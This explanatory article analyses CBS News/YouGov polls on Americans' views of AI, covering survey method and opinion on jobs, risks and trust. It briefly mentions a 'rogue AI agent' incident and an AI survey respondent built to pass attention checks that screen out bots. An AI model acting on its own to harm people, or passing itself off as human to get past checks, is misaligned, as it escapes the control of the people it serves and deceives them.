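# CBS News/YouGov polls on Americans' views of artificial intelligence

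## What are the CBS News/YouGov polls on AI, and how are they made?

CBS News, the news division of the American television network CBS, polls US adults throughout the year on politics, the economy and current events. YouGov, a survey company, interviews them online. Since at least March 2025, some of these polls have included questions about whether artificial intelligence will eliminate jobs, whether respondents use it, what they would trust it to do, and whether the government should restrict it.

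Anthony Salvanto, whom CBS News lists as its executive director of elections and surveys, oversees the polls. He has a doctorate in political science and joined the network in 2002. He also heads its Decision Desk, which estimates results on election nights.

AI is usually a small part of a longer questionnaire. The December 2025 poll had questions numbered up to 37, and three of them mentioned AI (CBS News, 2025). Most of the others were about President Trump's performance, prices, tariffs, health insurance, deportations and Venezuela. After each round of interviewing, or wave, CBS publishes toplines, a document with the exact wording of each question and the percentage choosing each answer. Crosstabs, which break the answers down by groups such as age and party, usually follow in the same file.

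CBS does not always release a whole questionnaire at once. Several toplines end with a note that CBS is holding some questions for future release, and the published question numbers have gaps. In the autumn 2025 wave, they jump from 9 to 21. The May 2026 AI questions came out in a separate file that begins at question 29. This matters a little for reading the results, because earlier questions can affect answers to later ones, and outsiders often cannot see what respondents were asked just before.

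### The waves

The earliest full set of AI questions found in CBS polling dates from March 2025, when CBS News (2025) asked thirteen in a row. That is still the broadest set with published toplines. CBS News (2025) asked about AI again in an economic poll that autumn, and CBS News (2026) did so in February 2026. The February wave and the one from December are easy to miss because neither was mainly about AI. CBS News (2026) asked more about AI in March 2026, and CBS News (2026) asked a short set of questions in May. The most recent wave appeared on September 18, 2026, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), an article by Salvanto, Jennifer De Pinto and Fred Backus.

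| Field dates | Adults | Margin of error (points) | AI subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24–26, 2025 | 2,351 | ±2.5 | Understanding and use of AI; AI against humans at nine tasks; false information; the economy; jobs in one's own field |
| September 30–October 2, 2025 | 2,489 | ±2.2 | The economy; jobs and working life in one's own field |
| December 17–19, 2025 | 2,300 | ±2.5 | Number of US jobs; whether government should promote or restrict AI; the Trump administration's attention to AI |
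| February 3–5, 2026 | 2,425 | ±2.4 | Number of US jobs; promote or restrict; jobs and working life in one's own field |
| March 16–19, 2026 | 2,500 | ±2.2 | Jobs; comfort with AI doing various tasks; promote or restrict; military use |
| May 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.7 | Number of US jobs; whether government will see that AI is used appropriately; AI companies' motives |
| Published September 18, 2026 | – | – | Harm to people; scientific advances; jobs; slowing or stopping development |

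The polls repeat few questions word for word. The toplines for December, February and May include an identical question about the number of US jobs, and those for December and February share one about promoting or restricting AI. Many of the other questions appeared only once, so their results can't show a trend.

### Other YouGov polls on AI

YouGov also runs polls on AI for itself and for other clients. Its polls for The Economist are the most likely to be mistaken for CBS polls. YouGov (2026) reported on one from February 13–16, 2026, ten days after CBS had asked about AI and jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers another, whose interviewing began on the day CBS published its September results. YouGov (2026) ran its own AI survey from March 31 to April 2, 2026. YouGov also conducted an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy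 Institute, an advocacy group.

CBS samples all adults in the United States, a slightly different population from the adult citizens covered by YouGov's own survey and its Economist polls. The wording of the questions differs more. In March 2025 CBS asked "Do you use AI for anything?" and 41% said yes; in the Economist poll of February 2026, 63% had used AI at some point. The 22-point difference is not a reliable measure of growth over those eleven months, because someone who tried a chatbot once and gave it up could truthfully answer no to the CBS question and still count among the 63%.

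The CBS and Economist polls draw on the same pool of volunteers, so agreement between their results is weak evidence that the pool resembles the country.

### From volunteers to a national sample

That pool is an opt-in panel, whose members signed up to take surveys rather than being drawn at random from the population. YouGov has to produce from it a sample that resembles the adult public. In its method notes, CBS lists the traits used in weighting but otherwise says only that YouGov selected respondents to be representative. YouGov's notes for other clients include more of the procedure, and it is reasonable to assume that the CBS polls work in much the same way.

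YouGov begins with a template that shows what a good random sample would look like. For an Economist poll in July 2026, YouGov (2026) made the template by drawing a random sample of people from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large household survey by the Census Bureau. It stratified the draw by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, sampling within each group so that every group got its proper share. YouGov does not interview the people in the template.

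YouGov then looks for panel members who resemble the people in the template, and it interviews more of them than it needs. For a University of Massachusetts Lowell poll, for example, it interviewed 1,092 people and matched them down to a final sample of 1,000 (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026, *National Survey of American Adults*).

Matching is never exact, so YouGov's last step is to weight the sample, counting some respondents more and others less until it agrees with the population on chosen traits. If a group makes up 5% of adults but only 4% of the sample, each of its members counts as 1.25 people. For the May 2026 wave, YouGov weighted by gender, age, race and education, using Census Bureau figures, and by vote in the 2024 presidential election. CBS News (2025) lists the same traits for the autumn 2025 wave. The weights in May ran from 0.1 to 5.0, so the most heavily weighted respondent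 counted fifty times as much as the least heavily weighted.

Weighting by 2024 vote is meant to keep either candidate's supporters from being over-represented. It does not fix the shares of people who call themselves Democrats, Republicans or independents, which change between polls. Republicans made up about 33% of the weighted sample in March 2025 and 30% in May 2026, while independents went from 31% to 34%. If people with weak loyalties leave a party, those who remain will look more partisan on AI even if no individual has changed their mind. Trends within parties are therefore less reliable than trends for the whole public.

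Most of the AI questions are forced choices, with no "not sure" option. Respondents can apparently skip a question, but almost none do. In the May 2026 wave, which interviewed 2,064 people, the weighted count of answers never falls below 2,054. When CBS did offer a way to express uncertainty, many respondents used it. In March 2025, for example, 31% chose "Don't know" when asked whether AI would create more problems than it solves. Many of the opinions in the forced-choice results are therefore probably lightly held.

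### Working out the margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would normally move a percentage. CBS uses the conventional 95% level, meaning that about 95 samples in 100 would land inside the range. The formula in its toplines is

100 × √((1 + CV²) / n)

where n is the number of people who answered and CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, that is, their standard deviation divided by their mean. The formula is easier to follow without the CV. In a plain random sample, the 95% margin for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which is very nearly 1/√n. For 2,064 people that comes to ±2.2 points. Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because a few heavily counted people can swing the result, and the term 1 + CV² adds a penalty for this.

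In the May 2026 wave, the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so CV is 0.8 and CV² is 0.64. The margin of error is then the square root of (1 + 0.64)/2,064, which is 0.0282, or ±2.8 points, while CBS published ±2.7. Rounding in the standard deviation explains most of the gap but not all of it, since even 0.75, the lowest value that rounds to 0.8, gives ±2.75. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. By these figures, the 2,064 interviews provide about as much information as 1,260 from a simple random sample.

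The margins in the table depend on the weights as well as the number of interviews. The autumn 2025 wave had only 6% more respondents than the March 2025 wave, which alone would have cut the margin from 2.5 to about 2.4. It fell to 2.2 because the weights were more even.

A change between two waves is less certain than either figure, since chance affects both. The margin of error for the change is the square root of the sum of the two waves' squared margins. For December 2025 and May 2026 that is √(2.5² + 2.7²), or about 3.7 points; for March and May 2026 it is 3.5. Toplines are also rounded to whole numbers, which can shift a difference by up to a point. About 4 points is a sensible threshold for distinguishing a change from chance in the full sample. The share of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 59% in December to 62% in February and 65% in May. Neither 3-point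 increase reaches the threshold, but the 6-point increase from December to May does. Someone who checks twenty questions for changes should still expect about one to pass the threshold by chance.

The margin of error is much larger for smaller groups. Adults under 30 had a weighted count of 415 in May 2026. Scaling up the published margin, 2.7 × √(2,064/415), gives about ±6 points for this group, and a gap between them and people aged 45 to 64 has to reach nearly 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These figures may be somewhat too low, because a weighted count is not the number of people interviewed. If YouGov had to weight young adults up, fewer than 415 of them took part. For Black respondents, with a weighted count of about 254, the margin is closer to ±8 points. CBS does suppress results for the very smallest groups, as in February 2026, when it printed asterisks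 in place of percentages for workers aged 65 and over, whose weighted count was 62.

### The dispute over opt-in panels

The margin of error covers only chance error. CBS warns in a note that the margin leaves out "potential selection bias in panel participation or in response to a particular survey". Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. If people who join online panels differ from everyone else in some other way that affects their answers, the error remains however large the sample is. People who volunteer for online surveys are presumably more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education, and the weights don't include comfort with technology. This bias seems most likely to affect the figures for how many Americans use AI, probably by making them too high.

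The usual alternative is a probability-based panel, whose organisers recruit members by random selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used one to survey 1,320 adults about AI in the summer of 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. That is wider than the margin on any CBS wave in the table, but the narrower margins don't by themselves show that the CBS polls are better. Annenberg's margin has a firmer basis because the theory behind the formula assumes random recruitment.

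Pew Research Center has raised a different criticism: some opt-in respondents give false answers, perhaps to finish quickly and collect a reward. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a Pew experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the real share is practically zero. Pew also re-examined an Economist/YouGov poll from December 2023 in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. On Pew's own probability panel, 3% of that age group agreed. So false answers have affected YouGov's panel too, and the problem was worst among young adults.

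Careless respondents of this sort tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, so four yes-or-no questions that CBS asked in May 2026 about the aims of AI companies offer a rough check on its data. Adults under 30 said yes less often than every older group on three of the questions and about as often on the fourth, whereas widespread yes-saying would have produced a different pattern. In the same poll, 13% of under-30s said government policy "certainly will" make sure that AI is used appropriately, compared with 3% to 5% in the older groups. That could be real confidence, but "certainly will" was the first answer printed, so some of them may have just clicked the top option.

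*Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*, a 2016 Pew study, compared nine opt-in samples with benchmarks from government surveys and found that YouGov's had the smallest average error. Pew linked that result to YouGov's unusually elaborate selection and weighting. This is good evidence that opt-in panels vary a great deal and that YouGov's was among the better ones. But the study is ten years old, and neither matching nor weighting can detect respondents who lie about their age.

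The newest threat is software that fills in surveys. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Pollsters use these trick questions to catch bots and inattentive people. Westwood showed that such fraud is feasible, but he did not measure how common it is on YouGov's panel or any other.

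These problems can distort a single result more than a change between polls. A bias that stays the same from wave to wave largely cancels out when one CBS result is subtracted from another, so a 6-point rise on an identical question is more reliable than either of the two percentages. The bias cancels out only if the panel stays similar, and a growing number of automated respondents would change the panel.

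## What do Americans expect AI to do to jobs and the economy?

In the May 2026 wave, 65% of American adults said they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Fewer than half of workers expect it to reduce the number of jobs in their own field. Much of the apparent change in the results over time comes from CBS switching between these two questions.

In the older version of its question about jobs, CBS asks what AI will do "in the next ten years or so" to "the number of jobs available in your field of work". The newer version is about "the number of jobs available in the U.S." and has no time limit. Both versions have the same three answers: AI will increase the number of jobs, decrease it or have no effect.

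| Wave | Who answered | Which jobs | Expecting fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Workers | Own field, ten years | 42% |
| September–October 2025 | All adults | Own field, ten years | 46% |
| December 2025 | All adults | US, no time limit | 59% |
| February 2026 | Workers | Own field, ten years | 47% |
| February 2026 | All adults | US, no time limit | 62% |
| March 2026 | All adults | US | "Big majorities" |
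| May 2026 | All adults | US, no time limit | 65% |

In March 2025, CBS News asked only people working full or part time how AI would affect the number of jobs in their own field. 42% expected fewer jobs, 22% expected more and 36% expected no effect. That autumn, CBS News asked all adults the same question, and 23% expected more jobs and 31% no effect. Fewer than half of them had a job, so most of the answers came from retired people, students and others who had to decide for themselves what their field was. In February 2026, CBS News again asked only workers, and 17% expected more jobs and 36% no effect.

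When asked about jobs nationally, 21% of Americans expected AI to lead to more jobs in February and 18% did in May. The share expecting no effect was 16% in February and 17% in May. In the March 2026 poll, "big majorities" expected fewer US jobs, according to CBS News (2026), which gave the percentage only in a chart. In September, CBS News described Americans as "concerned that AI may take jobs".

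### Why 42% and 65% are not a trend

Pessimism is 23 points higher in the last row of the table than in the first, fourteen months earlier, but most of the difference comes from a change in the question. The first row uses a question about respondents' own field, and the last uses one about the country as a whole. When CBS News asked both in the same poll in February 2026, pessimism was 15 points higher on the national question. The remaining 8 points come from a 5-point rise on the own-field question between March 2025 and February 2026 and a 3-point rise on the national question between February and May.

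Some of the 15-point difference could arise because all adults answered one question and only workers answered the other. This effect is probably small, because CBS News reported in the autumn that people with jobs and people without them were both negative on balance about their fields, and the 46% for all adults that autumn falls between the two figures for workers.

The two questions differ most in the share of people who choose "no effect", which was 36% for their own field in February but 16% for the country. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March 2026, found a similar contrast. 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem readier to predict a tougher market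 than to picture themselves losing out. That may be right, but the results would look much the same if workers were judging their own fields accurately. If AI removed jobs from only half the fields in the economy, the national total would fall, and workers in the other half would be correct to call their own field safe.

The national question shows a 6-point rise from December 2025 to May. For workers' own fields, the only like-for-like comparison is between March 2025 and February 2026. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by 5 points, which on its own could be chance, since the margin of error for a change between two groups of roughly 1,000 workers is about the same size. But the share expecting more jobs also fell by 5 points, so the gap between the two answers widened from 20 points to 30, and the margin of error on that change is only about 8. Workers probably became more pessimistic,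 but by much less than 23 points.

### Easier work and a worse economy

CBS also asked whether AI would make jobs in the respondent's field easier or harder to do over the next ten years or so, and whether "the development of AI and AI companies" would be good or bad for the economy.

| Answer | March 2025 | September–October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in own field easier | 39% (workers) | 35% (all adults) | 35% (workers) |
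| Jobs in own field harder | 26% (workers) | 27% (all adults) | 32% (workers) |
| Good for the economy | 37% | 25% | – |
| Bad for the economy | 45% | 57% | – |

Workers who answered "easier" outnumbered those who answered "harder" by 13 percentage points in March 2025 and by 3 in February 2026. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop that large, but CBS also changed the question. In 2025 it asked about the way people in the field "do their jobs", and in 2026 it asked about AI's impact "in your field of work", which may have made respondents think of layoffs as well as daily tasks.

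Workers with higher incomes were more likely to expect AI to make jobs in their field easier. In February, 45% of workers with family incomes above $100,000 expected this, compared with 24% of those below $50,000. But the higher-income workers were no more hopeful about the number of jobs. 50% of them expected fewer in their field, compared with 44% of the lower-income group.

Opinion on AI's effect on the economy changed faster than opinion on any of the jobs questions. CBS asked all adults about it in March and again in the autumn, in nearly the same words. Over those roughly six months, the share answering "good" fell by 12 points and the share answering "bad" rose by 12. Adults under 30 were the only age group more hopeful than worried in March, when 52% of them answered "good", but by the autumn that share had fallen to 32%.

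Some of the drop may come from the order of the questions. In March, respondents had just answered questions about AI, including several on what it does better than people. In the autumn, they had just compared the number of good local jobs with five years earlier, and 48% had said there were fewer. That could easily have made them gloomier about what AI companies will do. CBS also noted that Americans had become more negative about the job market over those six months.

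CBS did not let respondents answer that AI would do both good and harm. YouGov's February 2026 poll for The Economist did, and 24% chose that answer, while 45% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and 16% a mostly positive one. Those figures had barely changed since September 2025. If both series are right, opinion soured mostly in the spring and summer of 2025 and then levelled off.

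CBS did not define "good for the economy", so a respondent who expected AI to raise output could still answer "bad" if they were thinking mainly of jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults for Axios and the research firm CivicScience, in which people expected AI to grow the economy but not jobs.

### Differences by party, income and education

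In the May 2026 wave, 74% of Democrats, 68% of independents and 56% of Republicans expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs. In February the figures were 66%, 64% and 60%, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 6 points to 18 in three months. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although some of it could come from people changing the party they identify with. The national share rose even though it fell 4 points among Republicans, a drop small enough to be chance.

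People with higher incomes and more education are more pessimistic about the country's jobs. In February, 70% of adults with family incomes above $100,000 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 59% of those below $50,000. In May, the figure was 73% for white adults with a four-year degree and 66% for white adults without one. One likely reason is that more of them already use AI at work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers, and more white-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs (32% to 22%). But the two groups were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs overall, so use at work can't explain the whole pattern.

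In May, CBS News found that 78% of adults believed AI companies were trying to replace human workers, so at least 13% must believe this without expecting the number of jobs to fall.

### Comparing CBS with Pew and Quinnipiac

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the US "over the next 20 years". It found that 71% expected fewer, 5% expected more, 10% expected not much difference and 14% were "not sure". The 65% in CBS's poll a month earlier is 6 points lower than Pew's 71%, a bigger gap than chance would normally produce.

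The CBS poll had no "not sure" option, but that can't explain why its figure is lower than Pew's. If Pew had required its unsure respondents to choose, the 71% who answered "fewer" could only have stayed the same or risen. It would have reached 83% if the unsure respondents had split the same way as everyone else.

Pew's 20-year limit is a more plausible cause, since people who expect AI to take jobs eventually may not think that far ahead when a question gives no time frame. But Quinnipiac's question had no time limit either, and 70% of its respondents expected a decrease, which counts against this explanation. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities for people", and 5% of respondents volunteered "don't know" or gave no answer. None of these pollsters varied the time frame while keeping the rest of the question fixed, so its effect is unknown.

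Forced choice probably has more effect on the share of people who expect AI to create jobs, which was 5% in Pew's poll and 7% in Quinnipiac's but 18% in the May CBS wave. The best comparison is with the Economist poll of February 2026, because YouGov drew its sample from the same panel in the same month as a CBS wave. Nearly the same share expected fewer jobs in the two polls (63% and 62%), but only 7% expected more jobs in the Economist poll, compared with 21% in the CBS poll. Some other answer was given by 30% of the Economist sample and 16% of the CBS sample. Many people seem to choose "increase" in CBS polls because they have to choose something. CBS's finding that about one in five people expect more jobs is therefore weak evidence of optimism, and its finding that most people expect fewer is more reliable.

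All three organisations found pessimism rising. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the same question in April 2025 and March 2026, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Pew's figure rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Since Pew had already found 64% eight months before Quinnipiac found 56%, Quinnipiac's 14-point rise may overstate the change, but its two polls span most of the period when CBS asked only about people's own fields.

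### Two claims in CBS's reporting

CBS News (2026) wrote of the May 2026 results that a majority continued to think AI would take away US jobs, "as was true over the past year". CBS's published results support this only as far back as December 2025, when the question about US jobs first appears in its toplines. The only jobs result between May 2025 and that wave was the autumn's 46%, which was neither a majority nor about US jobs. CBS may have had more evidence in questions it did not publish.

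The claim probably describes the public accurately. Quinnipiac had found a majority in April 2025. In Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025), 67% of respondents interviewed that July said AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, though the question offered only that answer and its opposite.

In May, 57% of adults under 30 expected fewer US jobs, compared with 65% of those aged 30 to 44, 70% of those aged 45 to 64 and 66% of those 65 and over. CBS suggested that young people might be less pessimistic because they are more familiar with AI, a claim that is harder to defend than its other one. Under-30s did report more familiarity in March 2025, when 62% said they used AI and 83% felt they had a good understanding of it, compared with 25% and 49% of people 65 and over.

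But other groups that are more familiar with AI are not more optimistic. In March 2025, white adults with a degree were more likely to use AI than white adults without one (49% to 34%), and liberals were more likely to use it than conservatives (50% to 35%). In May 2026, white adults with a degree and liberals were also more pessimistic about jobs than their counterparts, and 78% of liberals expected fewer jobs, compared with 56% of conservatives. The age gap is also new. In February, the four age groups were within 2 points of one another, and young people are very unlikely to have become familiar with AI only after that.

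Other pollsters did not find young people less pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest group, expected fewer job opportunities, and the share fell with each older generation to 57% among people born before 1946. Triantoro's interpretation, that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions", was almost the opposite of CBS's. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 73% of under-30s in Pew's June poll expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024 and about the same as people aged 30 to 64.

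Pew's and Quinnipiac's results deserve more weight on this point because both select respondents at random, and opt-in panels are least reliable for young adults. Careless answers could be lowering the CBS figure, since someone who clicks at random among three options will choose "decrease" only a third of the time. But about a quarter of under-30s would have to answer that way to bring 65% down to 57%, so careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. CBS could test its own suggestion by comparing AI users with non-users of the same age, because in March 2026 it asked the same respondents whether they used AI and what they thought it would do to jobs.

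## What dangers do Americans see in AI, and what would they trust it to do?

Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, CBS News reported in September 2026. An even larger share worried about something else, apparently that people or governments would use the models to do harm. In a video summary that month, CBS News said "a large portion of Americans" believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans. No toplines for this wave have surfaced, so the exact percentages are unclear.

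Quinnipiac University found a similar order of concerns in a poll released twelve days later. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans had significant concerns about future AI threatening humans but were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. That order makes sense, because a person can fear misuse without believing that software could have aims of its own.

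Recent news may have raised the September figures, since CBS was covering "another incident involving a rogue AI agent" around the same time. CBS's earlier toplines have no question about AI acting on its own, so they can't show whether this fear has grown.

### Harm to people and a threat to humanity

No CBS wave seems to have asked directly whether AI threatens humanity as a whole. The closest is CBS News' *The A.I. Divide* (2025), an August streaming segment in which Salvanto presented new polling under the question of whether AI is a breakthrough for humanity or a threat to it. That question was the segment's theme, and respondents may not have been asked it.

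Many people could expect AI to harm someone without expecting it to wipe out humanity. They might, for example, expect driverless cars to hit pedestrians. CBS's September result is therefore no evidence that most Americans fear for human survival.

Quinnipiac did ask about human survival, and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to it. But someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably be concerned about a "potential" threat. In June 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between two views of AI: 49% chose the statement that it "threatens to harm humans and society" and 49% the more hopeful one. Harm to "society" could also include lost jobs or false news. Opinion may have soured in the fifteen months between the two polls, but the questions are too different to show by how much.

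Concern about control is also widespread. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Few people seem likely to object to that aim, so the figure probably overstates how many have a particular danger in mind.

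### How serious the risks are, by party

In the Economist poll of September 18–21, 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". If that sample had the same party mix as CBS's May sample, the overall figure would be about 42%. This is consistent with CBS's finding that most Americans worry about AI harming people, since someone can worry about a risk without considering it "very serious".

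The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans looks fairly new. When CBS asked in March 2025 whether AI would create more problems than it solves, 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans said it would. Democrats were the more trusting party in late 2024, when 56% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The change is hard to measure because the questions differ, but CBS's jobs question also showed the parties moving apart in 2026.

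### Hopes for science and medicine

Americans were optimistic about scientific advances in CBS's September poll, although CBS judged that pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall. In May, CBS News (2026) had found that 71% of adults believed AI companies were trying to achieve scientific and medical advances. This included 79% of Republicans, 70% of Democrats and 68% of independents. By age, 79% of people 65 and over believed it, compared with 65% of those under 30. The question was about companies' aims, so a "yes" doesn't mean the respondent expects them to succeed.

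Other pollsters found Americans more hopeful about AI in medicine than about AI in general. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University reported that Americans saw benefits for medical advances but harm to education. A year later, it found them divided over AI's effect on health care, which includes treatment by their own doctor as well as research. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October that majorities saw risks in AI and fewer saw benefits.

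### False information and telling AI from human work

In March 2025, CBS News asked whether people were concerned about the use of AI to create false or misleading information, pictures and videos. Half were very concerned, 38% somewhat concerned, 9% not too concerned and 2% not at all concerned. Most people will nearly always say they are concerned when a question names something bad, so the 50% who were very concerned are more informative than the combined 88%. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned (56% to 44%), as were white adults with a four-year degree compared with those without one (59% to 48%).

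When CBS asked people how well they could tell things produced by AI from things produced by a human, 10% answered "very well", 44% "somewhat well", 35% "not too well" and 11% "not well at all". Younger adults were much more confident. Among those under 30, 67% thought they could tell the difference at least somewhat well, as did 68% of those aged 30 to 44, compared with 48% of people aged 45 to 64 and 34% of those 65 and over. CBS did not show respondents any examples, so the poll did not test whether the younger groups were right.

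Adults under 30 were also the least likely age group to be very concerned about false information (43%). But greater confidence in spotting fakes did not always go with less concern. Liberals were more confident than conservatives that they could spot a fake (65% to 50%) and also more often very concerned (59% to 49%). One plausible reason is that people who trust their own ability to spot fakes still worry that others will be fooled.

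### More problems or more solutions

CBS's broadest question about AI in March 2025 was whether it would create more problems than it solves. Forty-four percent thought it would, 25% thought it would solve more than it creates, and 31% didn't know. Men and women differed far more than Democrats and Republicans. Men expected more problems by 41% to 32%, and women by 48% to 18%. Adults under 30 were almost evenly split (36% to 35%), while people aged 45 to 64 were the most negative age group (52% to 17%).

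Those percentages depend heavily on the answers CBS offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Pew therefore had nearly six negative answers for each positive one, while CBS had fewer than two. CBS offered "Don't know" but no middle position, so its 25%, like the share expecting more jobs, may include people who are not firmly optimistic.

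The finding that most people with an opinion view AI negatively is more reliable. Among CBS's respondents who didn't answer "Don't know", 64% expected more problems. All five of Roser's surveys found more negative views than positive ones. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm.

A negative answer can reflect quite mild feelings. In YouGov's own survey in spring 2026, 54% of people described themselves as cautious about advances in AI, 47% as concerned and 38% as sceptical. People could choose more than one description, and many did.

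### More use without more trust

More people started using AI while these worries persisted. CBS found that 41% of adults used it for anything in March 2025. A year later a majority did, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), and use rose across age, education and racial groups. The overall increase was at least 9 points, and chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 3 between those two polls.

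Most of this use was personal. Among AI users in March 2025, 57% used it mostly for personal purposes, 15% mostly for work and 28% about equally for both. The last two groups, who used AI substantially for work, made up roughly 18% of all adults. In March 2026, CBS again described use as mostly personal.

In the Economist poll of March 6–9, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 and 52% of those 65 and over had ever used AI. People who called themselves very liberal were more likely than the very conservative to have used it (71% vs. 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). CBS's March 2025 finding that liberals are more likely to use AI may therefore not hold for regular use.

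Although AI use rose, people did not feel they understood it better. In March 2025, 67% of adults told CBS they had a good understanding of what AI is, and 24% of all adults called theirs very good. Quinnipiac, which offered four levels to choose from, found that 47% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025 and 45% did in March 2026. It also found almost no change over that year in how often people thought they could trust AI-generated information.

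Many people had not planned to use AI. In March 2025, 61% told CBS that AI would change society more than the internet did, yet 63% thought people didn't need to use it to keep up with the times. Three months later, Gallup found that 64% planned to resist using it in their own lives for as long as possible. If CBS's finding that a majority use AI is right, some of them must have given in or found AI built into products they already used.

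Using AI regularly doesn't seem to remove people's worry about it. In August 2026, Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

### Nine tasks, compared with humans

In March 2025, CBS News asked whether AI could "today" do each of nine things better than humans, worse or about the same.

| Task | AI better | AI worse | About the same |
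|---|---|---|---|
| Searching online | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Correcting grammar and writing | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Analysing data | 62% | 14% | 24% |
| Giving accurate information | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Creating art | 25% | 47% | 28% |
| Medical diagnosis | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Financial and economic decisions | 23% | 42% | 34% |
| Customer service | 19% | 53% | 28% |
| Driving | 12% | 65% | 23% |

Americans were clearly more likely to rate AI better than worse at three clerical tasks, and more likely to rate it worse at five other tasks. They split almost evenly three ways on its ability to produce accurate information, with Republicans much more favourable (41% better, 23% worse) than independents (30% better, 37% worse).

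The "worse" column alone makes opinion look more hostile to AI than it was. Most people rated AI below humans only for driving and customer service, while 52% thought it was at least as good as humans at medical diagnoses and 57% thought so for financial decisions.

These ratings are from early 2025 and may be out of date, because AI has improved quickly since then. CBS does not appear to have asked the same question again.

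### What people are comfortable letting AI do

In March 2026, CBS asked people which tasks on a list they would be comfortable having AI do. They were comfortable with proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. For some of these four tasks, far more people were uncomfortable than comfortable.

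Asking whether people are comfortable with AI doing a task is different from asking whether they think it does the task better than humans. Comfort depends on AI's skill, but also on what happens after a mistake, who takes responsibility for it, whether the company behind the system will misuse private information, and whether the person likes dealing with a human. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University separated skill from these other concerns by asking people to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Of those asked, 81% still wanted AI and a human to read the scans together.

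Answers about driving also suggest that people's comfort with AI doesn't always follow how skilled they think it is. In 2025, 73% of people 65 and over thought AI drove worse than humans, compared with 52% of those under 30. A year later, CBS found "only slight differences by age" in comfort across its list, which included riding in an AI taxi.

Most Americans in 2025 thought AI was better than humans at analysing data, but in 2026 CBS reported "some collective skepticism" about whether the military should use it to analyse military and intelligence data. Earlier that month, YouGov had found that many Americans thought AI companies should be able to limit how the US military uses their tools. People who distrust the armed forces or the companies could object to such a use even if the software works well.

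### Does the size of the consequences explain it?

According to CBS, people accept AI for tasks that are impersonal, boring or unlikely to affect them directly, and resist it where the effects are immediate and "perhaps more consequential". The March 2026 list fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler one that people are uncomfortable with AI doing things they think it does badly. People had already rated AI better than humans at searching and proofreading, while more people had rated it worse than better at diagnosis, finance and driving.

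Quinnipiac's scan question is the best evidence that doubts about AI's skill don't fully explain people's reluctance to rely on it, because the pollster told respondents to assume that AI was more accurate. The question also suggests that "resist" is too strong a word. The 81% rejected leaving AI alone with a task that could decide whether a doctor catches a cancer, but they did not reject using AI for it. A question about having AI do something for you can't separate those two positions unless it also offers the option of a human working alongside the AI.

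CBS's explanation only half fits military analysis. The work is highly consequential, but for most respondents it is also impersonal and remote, which by CBS's account should have made them more willing to accept AI doing it.

In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 53% accepted AI for identifying police suspects, but 67% rejected it for screening loan applications and 64% for job applications. A wrongful arrest is worse than being denied a loan, so the size of the consequences can't explain that order. A better guess is that most people can picture themselves applying for a loan or a job, and few picture themselves as suspects. That fits CBS's point about direct personal effects, but it doesn't explain the doubts about military analysis.

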